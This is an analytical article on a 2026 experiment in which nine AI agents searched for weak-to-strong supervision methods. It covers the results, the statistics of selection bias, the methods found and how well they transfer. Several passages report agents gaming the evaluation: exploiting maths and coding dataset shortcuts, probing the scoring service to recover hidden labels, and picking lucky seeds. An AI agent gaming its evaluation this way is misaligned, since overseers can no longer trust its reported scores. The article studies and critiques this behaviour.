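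Fresh test items give an unbiased score for the final method only if the researcher commits to that method before seeing the result. If a researcher tests five equally good finalists on a fresh set of 1,000 items and reports the highest score, luck inflates that score by about 0.08. Fresh items also need gold labels. Splitting an existing set in half avoids that expense but raises the standard error from 0.07 on the full set to about 0.10 on each half, which makes the search noisier and the final result less precise. Splitting is usually still worthwhile, since an imprecise score is easier to interpret than one inflated by an unknown amount. Fresh items from the same dataset remove the inflation due to luck, but they contain the same shortcuts, so a method that relies on those shortcuts can still score well.

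## The 2026 experiment in which AI agents searched for weak-to-strong methods

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an experiment in which they gave the weak-to-strong problem to a team of nine AI agents. Two of the researchers had first spent a week tuning known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Starting from that work, the agents recovered 97% within five days. The agents almost certainly found better methods, but they worked under very different conditions from the researchers, and they guided their search with the same test scores that measured their progress.

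### The models and the data

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, openly available models from Alibaba with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the models was substantial, the supervisor still did better than chance, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

Short runs let agents try many ideas, but using small models also affects which ideas succeed. Approaches that used reinforcement learning or put worked examples in the prompt mostly failed, which the researchers attribute to the models' limited abilities. The same approaches might work on larger models.

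The researchers built three testbeds, all with binary labels. In the chat testbed, a model judges which of two replies is better. In the maths and coding testbeds, it judges whether a solution is correct. Each testbed has one training split for the teacher, another for the student, and two test splits, one similar to the training data and one less similar.

| Testbed | Training data and similar test items | Less similar test items |
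|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which contain human ratings of chat replies | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two test sets for reward models |
| Maths | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a large problem collection | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US school competition |
| Coding | Easy to medium problems from TACO, a set of programming problems | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

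The researchers tried to remove easy ways of guessing the labels. They made sure that models could not solve the tasks by remembering pretraining text. For the coding tasks, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at each difficulty level, because otherwise a model could score well by rejecting every solution to a hard problem. They also collected the solutions from many language models, so that one model's style would not reveal whether a solution was correct.

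Agents still gamed the maths and coding tasks, so Wen and colleagues ran the main search on chat, which was harder to game, and used maths and coding only to test finished methods.

### What two people achieved in a week

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The first was plain training on the weak labels, and the second used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The third, a form of unsupervised elicitation, relied on the student's own answers. The fourth, critic training, used reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge. The researchers also tried asking the student directly, using a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimised for its own pretrained models.

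The best PGR on chat was 0.23, measured on both kinds of test items. Burns and colleagues found similar results on OpenAI's chat comparisons, where plain training almost never got above 0.2, so there is no sign that the two people did unusually badly.

However, the four methods leave out the confidence loss and the extra training on the text of chat replies. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, that training raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. A similar gain here would have lifted the human baseline to between 0.33 and 0.43, still less than half of what the agents reached.

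### How the agents worked

Each of the nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in its own sandbox. The agents had helper code for training and running models, and working versions of the human baselines. They could post findings to a forum the whole team read, upload their code to a shared store, and download other agents' code. The researchers kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so agents could not delete them by accident.

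The sandboxes contained no gold labels, so agents got each method's PGR from the scoring service. According to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the released code, the service calculates PGR from accuracy. Agents could submit any number of times, and some used the service to recover a few hidden labels.

Each agent also received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's two examples are to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and to change how much weight each training example gets. The agents then chose their own ideas and experiments.

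### The score and what it cost

The team reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat after 800 total hours of work, or about 89 per agent. Computing and model use cost roughly $18,000, about $22 per agent-hour.

That figure seems to cover only those 800 hours. If so, it leaves out a second team that the researchers ran for comparison, their many development runs, and the time staff spent building the testbeds.

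The agents also weren't clearly cheaper than people. Chen and colleagues, who later had agents work on other alignment problems, paid experienced researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, two people each working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800, not counting computing costs. The agents cost a similar amount but scored much higher.

### Whether different starting points helped

The second team also had nine agents, but none had an assigned direction. It improved more slowly and finished lower, though Anthropic says it still reached almost three times the human baseline. That would put its score a little under 0.7.

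Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, or combining several models. At each point in the search they then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and three on combining models, it is about 0.9, and if they all work in one family, it is 0. In the team without directions, entropy fell quickly as agents converged on a few families, including self-training, while the team with directions stayed varied.

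This is weak evidence, because there was only one team of each kind. The agents in a team read each other's findings, so they are not nine independent observations. The reported confidence intervals for entropy come from resampling the agents within each team, so they can't show how much a new team would have differed.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea with more teams and found no benefit. Their agents were training a model to refuse disguised harmful requests. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. Different ideas produced more variety at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the search all three groups were near 0.4 bits. The teams without human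 ideas had the highest average final score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The two results may be compatible, because the starting points in the later study were complete methods, whereas the April agents got only vague hints. During development, Wen and colleagues also tried giving agents specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance, and this worked much worse than vague directions. The ideas clustered around self-training, and many that sounded sensible did not work. Chen's agents also began by reading a shared survey of the literature, which may have drawn them towards the same methods.

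Still, seven teams per condition are much better evidence than one. Vague directions plausibly helped on this problem, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Running seven teams of each kind on the weak-to-strong task would cost about $250,000 at the original price.

### Complexity levelled off while the score rose

An agent could raise its score by combining many tricks, but the resulting method would be hard to reuse and would probably overfit the chat data. Wen and colleagues checked for this by tracking each method's lines of code, its lines of pseudocode, and a complexity rating from Claude. All three rose with PGR early in the search. Later, PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed.

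The agents also simplified their methods, often by removing components one at a time to see which ones mattered and dropping those that did nothing.

Code complexity that stays level is only mildly reassuring, however. Late in a search, an agent can improve its score without adding code, by adjusting settings or by picking lucky seeds, as some of these agents did. Level complexity therefore doesn't distinguish real refinement from lucky selection.

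The later study by Chen and colleagues also differed in that methods kept getting more complex on all ten of its alignment problems. More complex methods had higher scores overall, but mostly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

### Agents did better without a fixed workflow

In early versions, Wen and colleagues made agents follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train fully, analyse the results, and repeat. Agents did better with no prescribed steps. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, an agent that could choose its own steps would first run a small experiment to check it, instead of going straight to full training as it did under the fixed sequence.

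The researchers also prefer letting agents choose the next idea over evolutionary search, which selects and varies ideas according to their scores. An idea might get a negative PGR only because training became unstable. Evolutionary search could then drop that whole line of work, while an agent can find the problem in the training logs, fix the setting and try again.

Of the ways to share findings, agents did best when the system copied every finding into their own sandboxes. With a remote database, they could find only results they already knew to search for.

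All of these lessons come from development runs, and the researchers did not confirm them at full scale. Chen and colleagues found slight evidence that sharing helps. When they removed the forum from a search for ways to stop a model agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, the share of the possible improvement that the team achieved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they ran each version only once.

Giving agents freedom may work well here partly because they can quickly tell from the PGR when an idea is bad. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more open problems, the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, but they had no score to improve. They did all of the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected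 both results.

Those agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats, a kind of fix that can't improve a low PGR.

### Whether the human comparison was fair

Kirgis and colleagues describe the April result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison", which seems right. The two people tuned four existing methods, while the agents started with the code for those four and could invent new ones. The agents also had about seven times as many working hours, if the people worked eight-hour days.

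The agents could check their test score any number of times, but the write-up does not report how often the people checked theirs. Some of the agents' methods also needed much more compute. One of the best trains 16 students and combines their predictions, while plain weak-to-strong training needs only one.

The comparison therefore can't show that agents are better than people at this kind of research. A person with the same freedom and as many trials might also have scored well above 0.23.

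In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues compared agents with people by asking 28 experienced researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea, and then implementing the ideas themselves. The agents' best methods did better, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. People in the April experiment could revise but worked only with known methods, so neither experiment shows how well people would do if they could both propose new methods and revise them.

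A fairer contest would give people the same environment, computing budget and access to scores as the agents, then test each side's final method on new items. Another useful comparison would be to spend the same $18,000 on a simple automatic search over the settings of the four known methods. If that search reached 0.5, for example, a good part of the agents' lead would probably be due to the number of trials rather than their ideas.

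A lab that just wants better methods needs to know how far it can trust the 0.97, and fairness to the two people hardly matters for that purpose.

### How much of the rise could be luck

PGR rose from 0.23 to 0.97. Selection bias must account for some of this increase, but we can only estimate a range for its effect because the write-up by Wen and colleagues doesn't give the number of test items or the accuracy of the teacher and the ceiling model.

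The table shows how much luck would add, on average, to the best score if agents had tested 1,000 equally good methods with independent errors. The calculation assumes that students get about 70% of the items right. The assumptions of equal quality and independent errors probably both exaggerate the effect.

| Test items | Gap of 20 percentage points | Gap of 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 1.48 |
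| 300 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

If the gap between the two models was 20 points, luck could explain the whole rise only if the test had about 100 items. The test is probably much larger, since it draws on four public datasets. Luck could explain more of the rise if the gap was smaller, but the researchers chose this pair of models because the gap was substantial.

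Two things could make the bias larger. Results vary between training runs, and if their standard deviation were 0.06 in PGR, the figure for 1,000 items and a 20-point gap would increase from 0.23 to about 0.30. The agents also built new methods from earlier ones that had scored well. In Blum and Hardt's demonstration, combining lucky submissions inflated accuracy about twice as much as choosing the best one. A similar doubling here would bring 0.23 to nearly 0.5, well over half of the rise in PGR.

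These figures do not account for cheating. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up, but its examples come from maths and coding. The researchers had not predicted the hacks they found, so they may have missed others.

Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement was real. Wen and colleagues describe five quite different methods with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. Each was probably the best of several variants, so these scores are likely to be too high as well, but subtracting 0.2 from the lowest would still leave 0.42. The top method also beat the human baselines on maths and coding, which luck with the chat labels could not explain.

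The agents very likely beat 0.23 by a wide margin on this chat data, but their best score of 0.97 is much less reliable. A true PGR of 0.8 could easily have produced it, so it is weak evidence that the student matched a model trained on gold labels.

### Reruns by other researchers

Wen and colleagues released their code, datasets and baselines, but nobody outside the team appears to have published a rerun. *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a news report in The Decoder, is more sceptical than Anthropic's own account and mentions the failure on a production model in its headline, but it relies on Anthropic's figures and adds no new test. Kirgis and colleagues also cite the result without checking it.

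Anyone rerunning the search will need to choose carefully where the agent runs. SourcePulse warns that the simplest mode, an ordinary process on the user's own machine, may let the agent reach the gold labels. A high score from that mode would be very little evidence that the agent had found a good method. The code can also run agents in a separate container or on rented cloud machines.

Retraining the finished methods with new random seeds and testing them on chat items not used in the search would show fairly cheaply how much of the 0.97 score is real. Finding out whether agents can reliably reach such a score would require new teams to repeat the whole search, at about $18,000 per team.

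## The methods the agents found and how they work

Wen and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the methods the agents found for the chat task. All five end by fine-tuning the strong student on the weak teacher's labels or a corrected version of them. They differ mainly in how they estimate, without gold labels, which weak labels are likely to be wrong.

### Contrast-consistent search with evolution strategies (PGR 0.93)

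The highest-scoring of the five builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of reading answers from a model's activations without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it a year before Collin Burns led the weak-to-strong paper. It relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a question. For "Are cats mammals?", it works like this:

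1. Write the question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes the most obvious difference within each pair, which is the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

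[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

The result is a direction in the model's activations that ideally separates true statements from false ones. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same loss. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, with "true" assigned to whichever end scored better on the test questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% accuracy, and a probe trained on gold labels gave 83.7%.

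The agents' version contrasts the same two chat replies shown in both orders. It then uses the probe to decide which weak labels the student should see most often:

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Choose the end of the direction that agrees with the weak teacher on most items.
3. Give each training item a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower confidence multiplied by a small constant.
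4. Draw a new training set in proportion to the weights, include both orders of each pair, and fine-tune the student on it for one pass, using the weak teacher's probabilities as labels.
5. Refine the student with evolution strategies.

If the small constant were 0.1 and the confidences were 0.9 and 0.7, an item would get a weight of 0.9 if the probe and the teacher agreed and 0.07 if they disagreed. Items they agreed on would appear in the student's training about 13 times as often.

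Evolution strategies improve a model by trial and error, without calculating gradients. The program picks a random change δ to the model's weights, scores the model with δ added and with δ subtracted, and moves the weights in the better direction. Here it changes only part of a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. The score, called fitness, is the average over 200 unlabelled training items of

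(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

where p is the student's probability that the first reply shown is better, and p′ is the same probability after the replies swap places. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 prefers the same reply both times, and gets a fitness of 0.8. One that gives 0.9 both times just prefers whichever reply comes first, and gets 0.16.

The whole procedure runs 16 times with different random seeds. For each test item, the program averages each student's predictions over the two orders. It then converts the 16 results to log-odds, drops the highest 15% and the lowest 15%, and averages the rest.

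Neither the CCS loss nor the fitness score is specific to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe with the lowest possible CCS loss predicts it. They also randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and many of its probes predicted the added word perfectly.

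The fitness score has the same weakness. A student gets a perfect score if it always confidently prefers the longer reply, or even the worse one. Evolution strategies can therefore make the student more decisive and less sensitive to order, but it must first learn the right concept from the weak labels. It may not do so if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that is also prominent in the strong model's activations. For example, a weak teacher that favours long replies would agree with a probe that had found length instead of quality.

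### Posterior labels by expectation maximization (PGR 0.78)

The second method treats the weak label and the strong model's own opinion as two pieces of evidence and combines them with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the strong model gives a probability of 0.8 that a claim is true, such as "the first reply is better", and the weak label says "false". Suppose also that the weak teacher says "false" for 40% of true items and 70% of false ones. The probability that the claim is true, given both opinions, is

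(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 ≈ 0.70

This is the posterior, and because it is above 0.5, it overturns the weak label. If the strong model's prior had been 0.5, the posterior would have been 0.20 / 0.55 ≈ 0.36 and the weak label would have been kept. With this teacher, a "false" label is overturned whenever the strong model's prior probability of "true" is above about 0.64.

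The agents' program gets the prior by prompting the untrained strong model to choose the better of two replies, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. With three prompts, this gives six margins, each the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Their average gives the prior, and their spread shows how much the model's choice depends on the wording.

The teacher's error rates are harder to get without gold labels, so the method looks for the rates that make the observed weak labels most likely. Suppose the strong model gives every item in one large group a 0.8 probability of being true and every item in another large group a 0.3 probability, and the teacher labels 54% of the first group and 39% of the second "true". If the strong model's probabilities are accurate and the teacher is equally reliable in both groups, the only rates that fit are those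 in the example above, where the teacher labels 60% of true items and 30% of false ones "true".

The method fails if the strong model is overconfident. Suppose the real shares of true items in the two groups are 60% and 40%. The same weak labels would then come from a much better teacher, which labels 84% of true items and only 9% of false ones as true. When this teacher labels an item in the first group false, the correct posterior probability that the item is true is about 0.21. The method would still calculate 0.70 and overturn a label that is usually right.

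The full method lets the error rates vary by item, predicting them with logistic functions of four features: the weak teacher's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the margins agree with the weak label. Because the last feature depends on the same label that the error rates are supposed to predict, the fitted rates aren't strictly error probabilities. The result is closer to a learned rule for weighing the weak label against the margins.

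Expectation maximization (EM) is a standard way to fit a statistical model when some of the data is hidden, in this case the true labels. It alternates between estimating the hidden values and refitting the model. In each of two rounds, the agents' version trains the student on the posteriors, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and calculates new posteriors. The student's predictions should be better than the untrained model's, but if the first posteriors share a systematic error, the student will probably learn it, and its predictions will then seem to confirm it. Only the trained student is needed at test time.

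### Overlap density (PGR 0.75)

This method changes no labels. It scores every training item, keeps the top half with a balance between the two classes, and fine-tunes the student on that half. The score measures how well a weak label fits the way the strong model already organises the data. It uses the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each item at one of its layers, and adds up four signals:

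- **Predictability.** The program divides the data into parts, trains a simple classifier to predict weak labels from the embeddings in all parts but one, and applies it to the remaining part. An item scores well if the classifier predicts its label.
- **Agreement with neighbours.** This is the share of the items with the most similar embeddings that have the same weak label.
- **Density.** Items score higher if their neighbours are close, which penalises unusual items.
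- **Moderate uncertainty.** Items score highest when the weak teacher is about 89% sure of its label. The agents' reasoning was that greater confidence suggests a shortcut and less confidence suggests noise.

The program puts the four signals on a common scale, then adds them with different weights. It would probably drop an item labelled "second reply better" if most similar items had the opposite label and the classifier also predicted that label.

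This kind of filtering removes isolated mistakes well but is much less likely to remove systematic ones. If the weak teacher always labels longer replies as better and the strong model's embeddings represent length, the wrong labels will be easy to predict and will match their neighbours, so they will score highly.

### The two-phase confidence curriculum (PGR 0.68)

The simplest method trains the student in two phases. The student first makes two passes over the half of the data on which the weak teacher is most confident, then continues training with three passes over all of the data at half the learning rate. Multiplying passes by learning rate, with the first phase's rate counted as 1, gives a rough measure of each item's influence on the student, which is 3.5 for confident items and 1.5 for the rest.

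The agents called the method an MDL curriculum, after the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model of some data minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. A label to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits to describe, and one at 0.6 takes about 0.74. In practice the method just sorts by the teacher's confidence, because the program never measures the length of any model. A confident mistake therefore takes as few bits to describe as an equally confident correct answer.

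The method requires the teacher's confident labels to be more accurate than its other labels. Only the order of the confidences matters, so they don't have to be accurate as probabilities. This is a weaker requirement than the posterior method's. However, Burns and colleagues found that keeping only confident labels helped with quite inaccurate teachers but not with better ones.

The improvement is surprisingly large. Training on confident weak labels was one of the four methods the two researchers tuned by hand, and none of the four exceeded 0.23. The agents' version adds a second phase and particular training settings. Either these additions matter a great deal, or the human version was poorly tuned, or much of the 0.68 came from luck in the search. Running both versions with the same settings and several new seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

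### Epiplexity-based label smoothing (PGR 0.62)

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it using the minimum description length principle. It is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, among all programs that run within a time limit. Random noise has almost no epiplexity because no program can compress it. A convenient estimate is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss.

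The agents applied this idea to single items:

1. Split the training data in two. Train a copy of the strong model on the weak labels of each half and use it to label the other half. These "out-of-fold" labels come from a model that never saw the item's own weak label, so it can't simply have memorised the mistake.
2. Train another copy on the new labels, and record how much the loss on each item falls between the model's first and last encounters with it.
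3. Rank items by this fall. Leave the labels of the top 60% alone and move the others towards 0.5, which tells the student to be less sure.
4. Train the final student on all of the data with the adjusted labels.

Items in the bottom 40% have a rank r from 0 to 0.4, and each item's label moves (1 − r/0.4)² of the way to 0.5. A label of 0.9 becomes 0.875 at r = 0.3 and 0.675 at r = 0.1.

The fall in loss does not reliably show whether a label is correct. If the probability the model gives a correct label rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the loss falls by only 0.04, and the item may count as noise because it was too easy. If the model memorises a wrong label and the label's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss falls by 1.39, and the item appears to have a lot of structure. Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem because they define epiplexity for a whole dataset, not for individual items.

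Smoothing also never changes which answer a label favours, so any corrections to the weak labels must come from the out-of-fold step. That step may therefore account for much of the score.

### What the methods rely on

The five methods use four kinds of evidence about which labels to trust: the strong model's predictions, its internal representations, the weak teacher's confidence, and how training progresses.

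| Method | Main evidence | Other evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategies | Internal representations | Student's predictions, teacher's confidence | The most prominent consistent feature is the one people want |
| Posterior labels | Strong model's predictions | Teacher's confidence | The untrained model's probabilities are fairly accurate |
| Overlap density | Internal representations | Teacher's confidence | Wrong labels are scattered among right ones |
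| Confidence curriculum | Teacher's confidence | None | Confident labels are more often right |
| Epiplexity smoothing | Course of training | Student's out-of-fold predictions | Labels that the model learns slowly or not at all are noise |

The three highest-scoring methods use the strong model before it has trained on any weak labels. This fits the idea that weak-to-strong training mostly brings out abilities the student already has. The pattern is weak, because there are only five methods, each with one reported score, and the top one also uses 16 students. Wen and colleagues don't report how much each component contributes.

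If the strong model knows little about a task, its predictions and representations will be poor evidence about the labels. The curriculum should be least affected by this when choosing items, because it uses only the teacher to choose them. The student would still have to be able to learn the task.

Several components also depend on the form of the chat data. The first method tests consistency by swapping two replies, which it can do without extra data, but a maths solution judged correct or incorrect on its own has no pair to swap. The method would need a different contrast, such as adding "correct" or "incorrect" to the end of the solution. The error rates for true and false items and the preference for 89% confidence also assume two possible labels. None of the methods extends in an obvious way to training a model to write long answers.

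### Where the ideas came from

Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but they describe some as "alien", giving overlap density as the example. Shin, Cooper and Sala had proposed both the name and the central idea more than a year earlier in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) to explain why students can beat their teachers.

In this account, some items contain an easy pattern that both the weak teacher and the strong student can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. Overlap density is the share of items that contain both patterns. The teacher labels these overlapping items fairly accurately by using the easy pattern. The student can then learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to items that lack the easy one.

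Shin and colleagues also gave an algorithm for finding these items. It first sets aside the items on which the weak teacher is least confident, on the assumption that they contain only the hard pattern. From the rest, it picks those whose representations are most similar to an item in the first group. They tested it with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher, the same family and size as the agents' teacher, and Llama 3 8B as the student. Across 19 datasets, students generally improved more when a larger share of their training items overlapped.

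The agents' program never looks for items with only the hard pattern, so it can't measure overlap in this sense. Two of its four signals favour labels that are easy to predict from the embeddings, so they may well select items containing only the easy pattern. The agents seem to have taken the name and general aim, then built a fairly ordinary filter for noisy labels. The combination of signals may be new, but it isn't hard to understand.

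The other methods have human precedents too. CCS dates from 2022. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) had already used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies for a reward that compares a model's answers to two separate prompts, arguing that standard training can't compute a gradient across the two. The agents' fitness score also compares two prompts, but it uses probabilities rather than finished answers, so ordinary gradient descent could probably have optimised it as well.

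The posterior method resembles one from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene used EM to estimate the error rates of people recording medical information when the true answers were unknown. Shin and colleagues tested Snorkel, a related modern method that combines several unreliable sources of labels. The confidence curriculum extends one of the baselines whose code the agents received. The epiplexity method takes its central term from a paper that appeared about three months before Wen and colleagues reported their results.

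People also influenced which ideas the agents tried. A CCS probe is an interpretability tool, and several of the methods reweight or filter data, which matches the two starting directions Anthropic mentions. The agents still had to turn these suggestions into working programs, and some of the combinations appear to be their own. Probably the most original of the five methods uses agreement between CCS and a weak teacher to choose training data, then refines the student for consistency under swapping.

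### How far agents depart from human designs

In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured more systematically how much agents' methods differ from human ones. They collected 327 human methods for six standard machine learning tasks, such as recognising bird species and forecasting time series. Language models divided each task's methods into modules and listed the choices people had made for each module, and human experts reviewed and corrected the result.

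The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. If an agent's method matches a published one except for its loss function, the distance is 1. Differences in settings such as the learning rate don't count. Yang and colleagues compared each agent's method with the nearest human method in the collection. They tested six agent systems, each with and without a set of human papers and code, and allowed up to ten attempts in 24 hours.

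| Distance from the nearest human method | Share of agents' methods |
|---|---|
| Same choice in every module | 45.3% |
| Different in one module | 28.4% |
| Different in more than one module, or outside the design space | 26.3% |

About 3.2% of the agents' methods fell entirely outside the modules derived from human work, and none of these was in the top quarter of results for its task. Among the methods that did fit, 95.3% of the individual choices had already appeared in human work. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 combinations of agent, task and reference condition. In all ten, the best method combined the predictions of several models, as the agents' CCS method does.

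Only 16.4% of MLEvolve's methods were within one module of a human method, compared with 68.1% to 98.8% for the other five agents. MLEvolve also had the worst average rank, so being further from human methods was no sign of better ideas. Access to human papers made little difference, partly because agents opened only 5.4% of those they received. They seem to have relied mostly on what their underlying models had learned in pretraining.

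These percentages depend on how finely the researchers divided the methods into modules and how many human methods they collected. One task had 81 human methods, so an agent's method for it is fairly likely to resemble at least one of them. A useful comparison would be how closely a typical human method resembles the most similar earlier one, because people also mostly recombine known parts.

Yang and colleagues did not study weak-to-strong training, and their agents had far less time than the nine in the April experiment, but the five methods look similar to theirs by a rough count. The confidence curriculum differs from the baseline it extends by about one module. The CCS method differs from any single predecessor in at least three ways (how it chooses data, how it trains and how it combines students), but nearly every choice had a precedent.

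Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate the novelty of the agents' winning methods and of experienced researchers' ideas on two of their alignment problems. On reducing a model's tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, the agents' method scored 39 and the researchers' ideas 36. On reducing power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. By this measure the agents were about as original as the researchers, though a language model may not be a good judge of originality.

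Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which an agent could test a method only if the judge rated it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and these methods did at least as well on the benchmarks used in the search. In a separate behavioural audit, the more novel method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing agreement with users' mistakes.

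## Whether the discovered methods work on new tasks and models

A method that agents find on one chat dataset is useful for oversight only if it also works elsewhere. Success on a few more test questions is weak evidence that the method would work in training a commercial model.

### Five steps of transfer

The table lists five changes under which a method might have to keep working, roughly from least to most demanding, and gives the evidence on each from the April 2026 experiment.

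| What changes | Evidence from April 2026 |
|---|---|
| New items from the same dataset | HelpSteer test items count towards the chat PGR, but agents could check that score throughout the search |
| Harder or differently sourced items | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 items also count towards it, with the same problem |
| A new task type | Trials of two methods on maths and coding, with three good results out of four |
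| A new model pair | No test with other openly available models |
| A production system | Trial of one method on Claude Sonnet 4, with no clear gain |

The chat PGR is therefore not clean evidence of how the methods perform on new items, even though it covers two datasets that the students never trained on. The first clean test uses a new task type.

That test reuses only the method. For maths, the program trains a new teacher and a new student on maths data, following the steps that worked on chat. This is easier than asking a student trained on chat to judge maths, but it is the right test for an oversight method because people would want to rerun the method on each new problem.

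### From chat to maths and coding

Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had found on the chat testbed and applied them to the maths and coding testbeds. They retuned hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) but did not add or remove components. Anthropic reports that the top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the best human-tuned baseline on coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding.

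Wen and colleagues don't name the two methods, but they say the runner-up relies heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, the answers it gives when simply asked. Of the five methods with published pseudocode, the posterior method fits this description best, because it uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak labels with those predictions. It also had the second-highest chat score of the five. The top method is then presumably the one built on contrast-consistent search (CCS), or a close variant.

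The strong model's zero-shot predictions are much worse on code than on maths, and a simplified version of the posterior method shows how bad predictions could do harm. Suppose the strong model gives half of the coding solutions a 0.8 probability of being correct and the other half 0.3, but half of the solutions in each group are correct, so the probabilities don't help distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Suppose also that the weak teacher is right 70% of the time on both correct and incorrect solutions, so it labels 50% of each group "correct".

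The method estimates the teacher's error rates on the assumption that the strong model's probabilities are accurate. Under that assumption, only a teacher that labels at random would fit this pattern. The method therefore discards the teacher's labels and marks the whole first group correct and the whole second group incorrect, which lowers label accuracy from 70% to 50%. The agents' full version lets error rates vary between items, so it may not fail this completely.

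Retuning could have inflated all four results. Wen and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried or whether they used the test PGR to choose among them. If they took the best of 20 equally good settings, and each score had a standard error of 0.07, luck would raise the chosen score by about 0.13. That is small compared with 0.94 on maths, but about half of the top method's lead over the human baseline on coding. However, the baseline had some tuning too.

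If the top method was the CCS one, somebody presumably also had to choose a substitute for swapping the two chat replies.

### Shortcuts in the maths and coding data

Agents that worked directly on maths and coding found dataset shortcuts, which are patterns that let a program predict a dataset's labels without the ability the dataset is meant to test. On maths, the most common answer to a problem is often the right one. Suppose a problem comes with eight solutions. Four give the correct answer, 204, and the others give 96, 113, 198 and 198. A program can label all eight correctly, without doing any maths, by marking as correct only the solutions that give the most common answer.

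The coding shortcut was possible because the solutions came from many language models, which was meant as a precaution. An agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were right more often. For example, if one model wrote half of the solutions and was right 80% of the time, and another wrote the rest and was right 20% of the time, labelling all of the first model's solutions correct and all of the second's incorrect would give 80% accuracy.

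Both testbeds had an out-of-distribution test split, made up of problems less similar to the training data. Researchers often use such splits to catch methods that have learned only the peculiarities of their training data, but the shortcuts still worked on these. The problems were different, but the researchers presumably gathered solutions to them in the same way. Correct answers to a hard problem still match, while wrong ones tend to differ, and a model that writes better code on easy problems probably also does so on hard ones.

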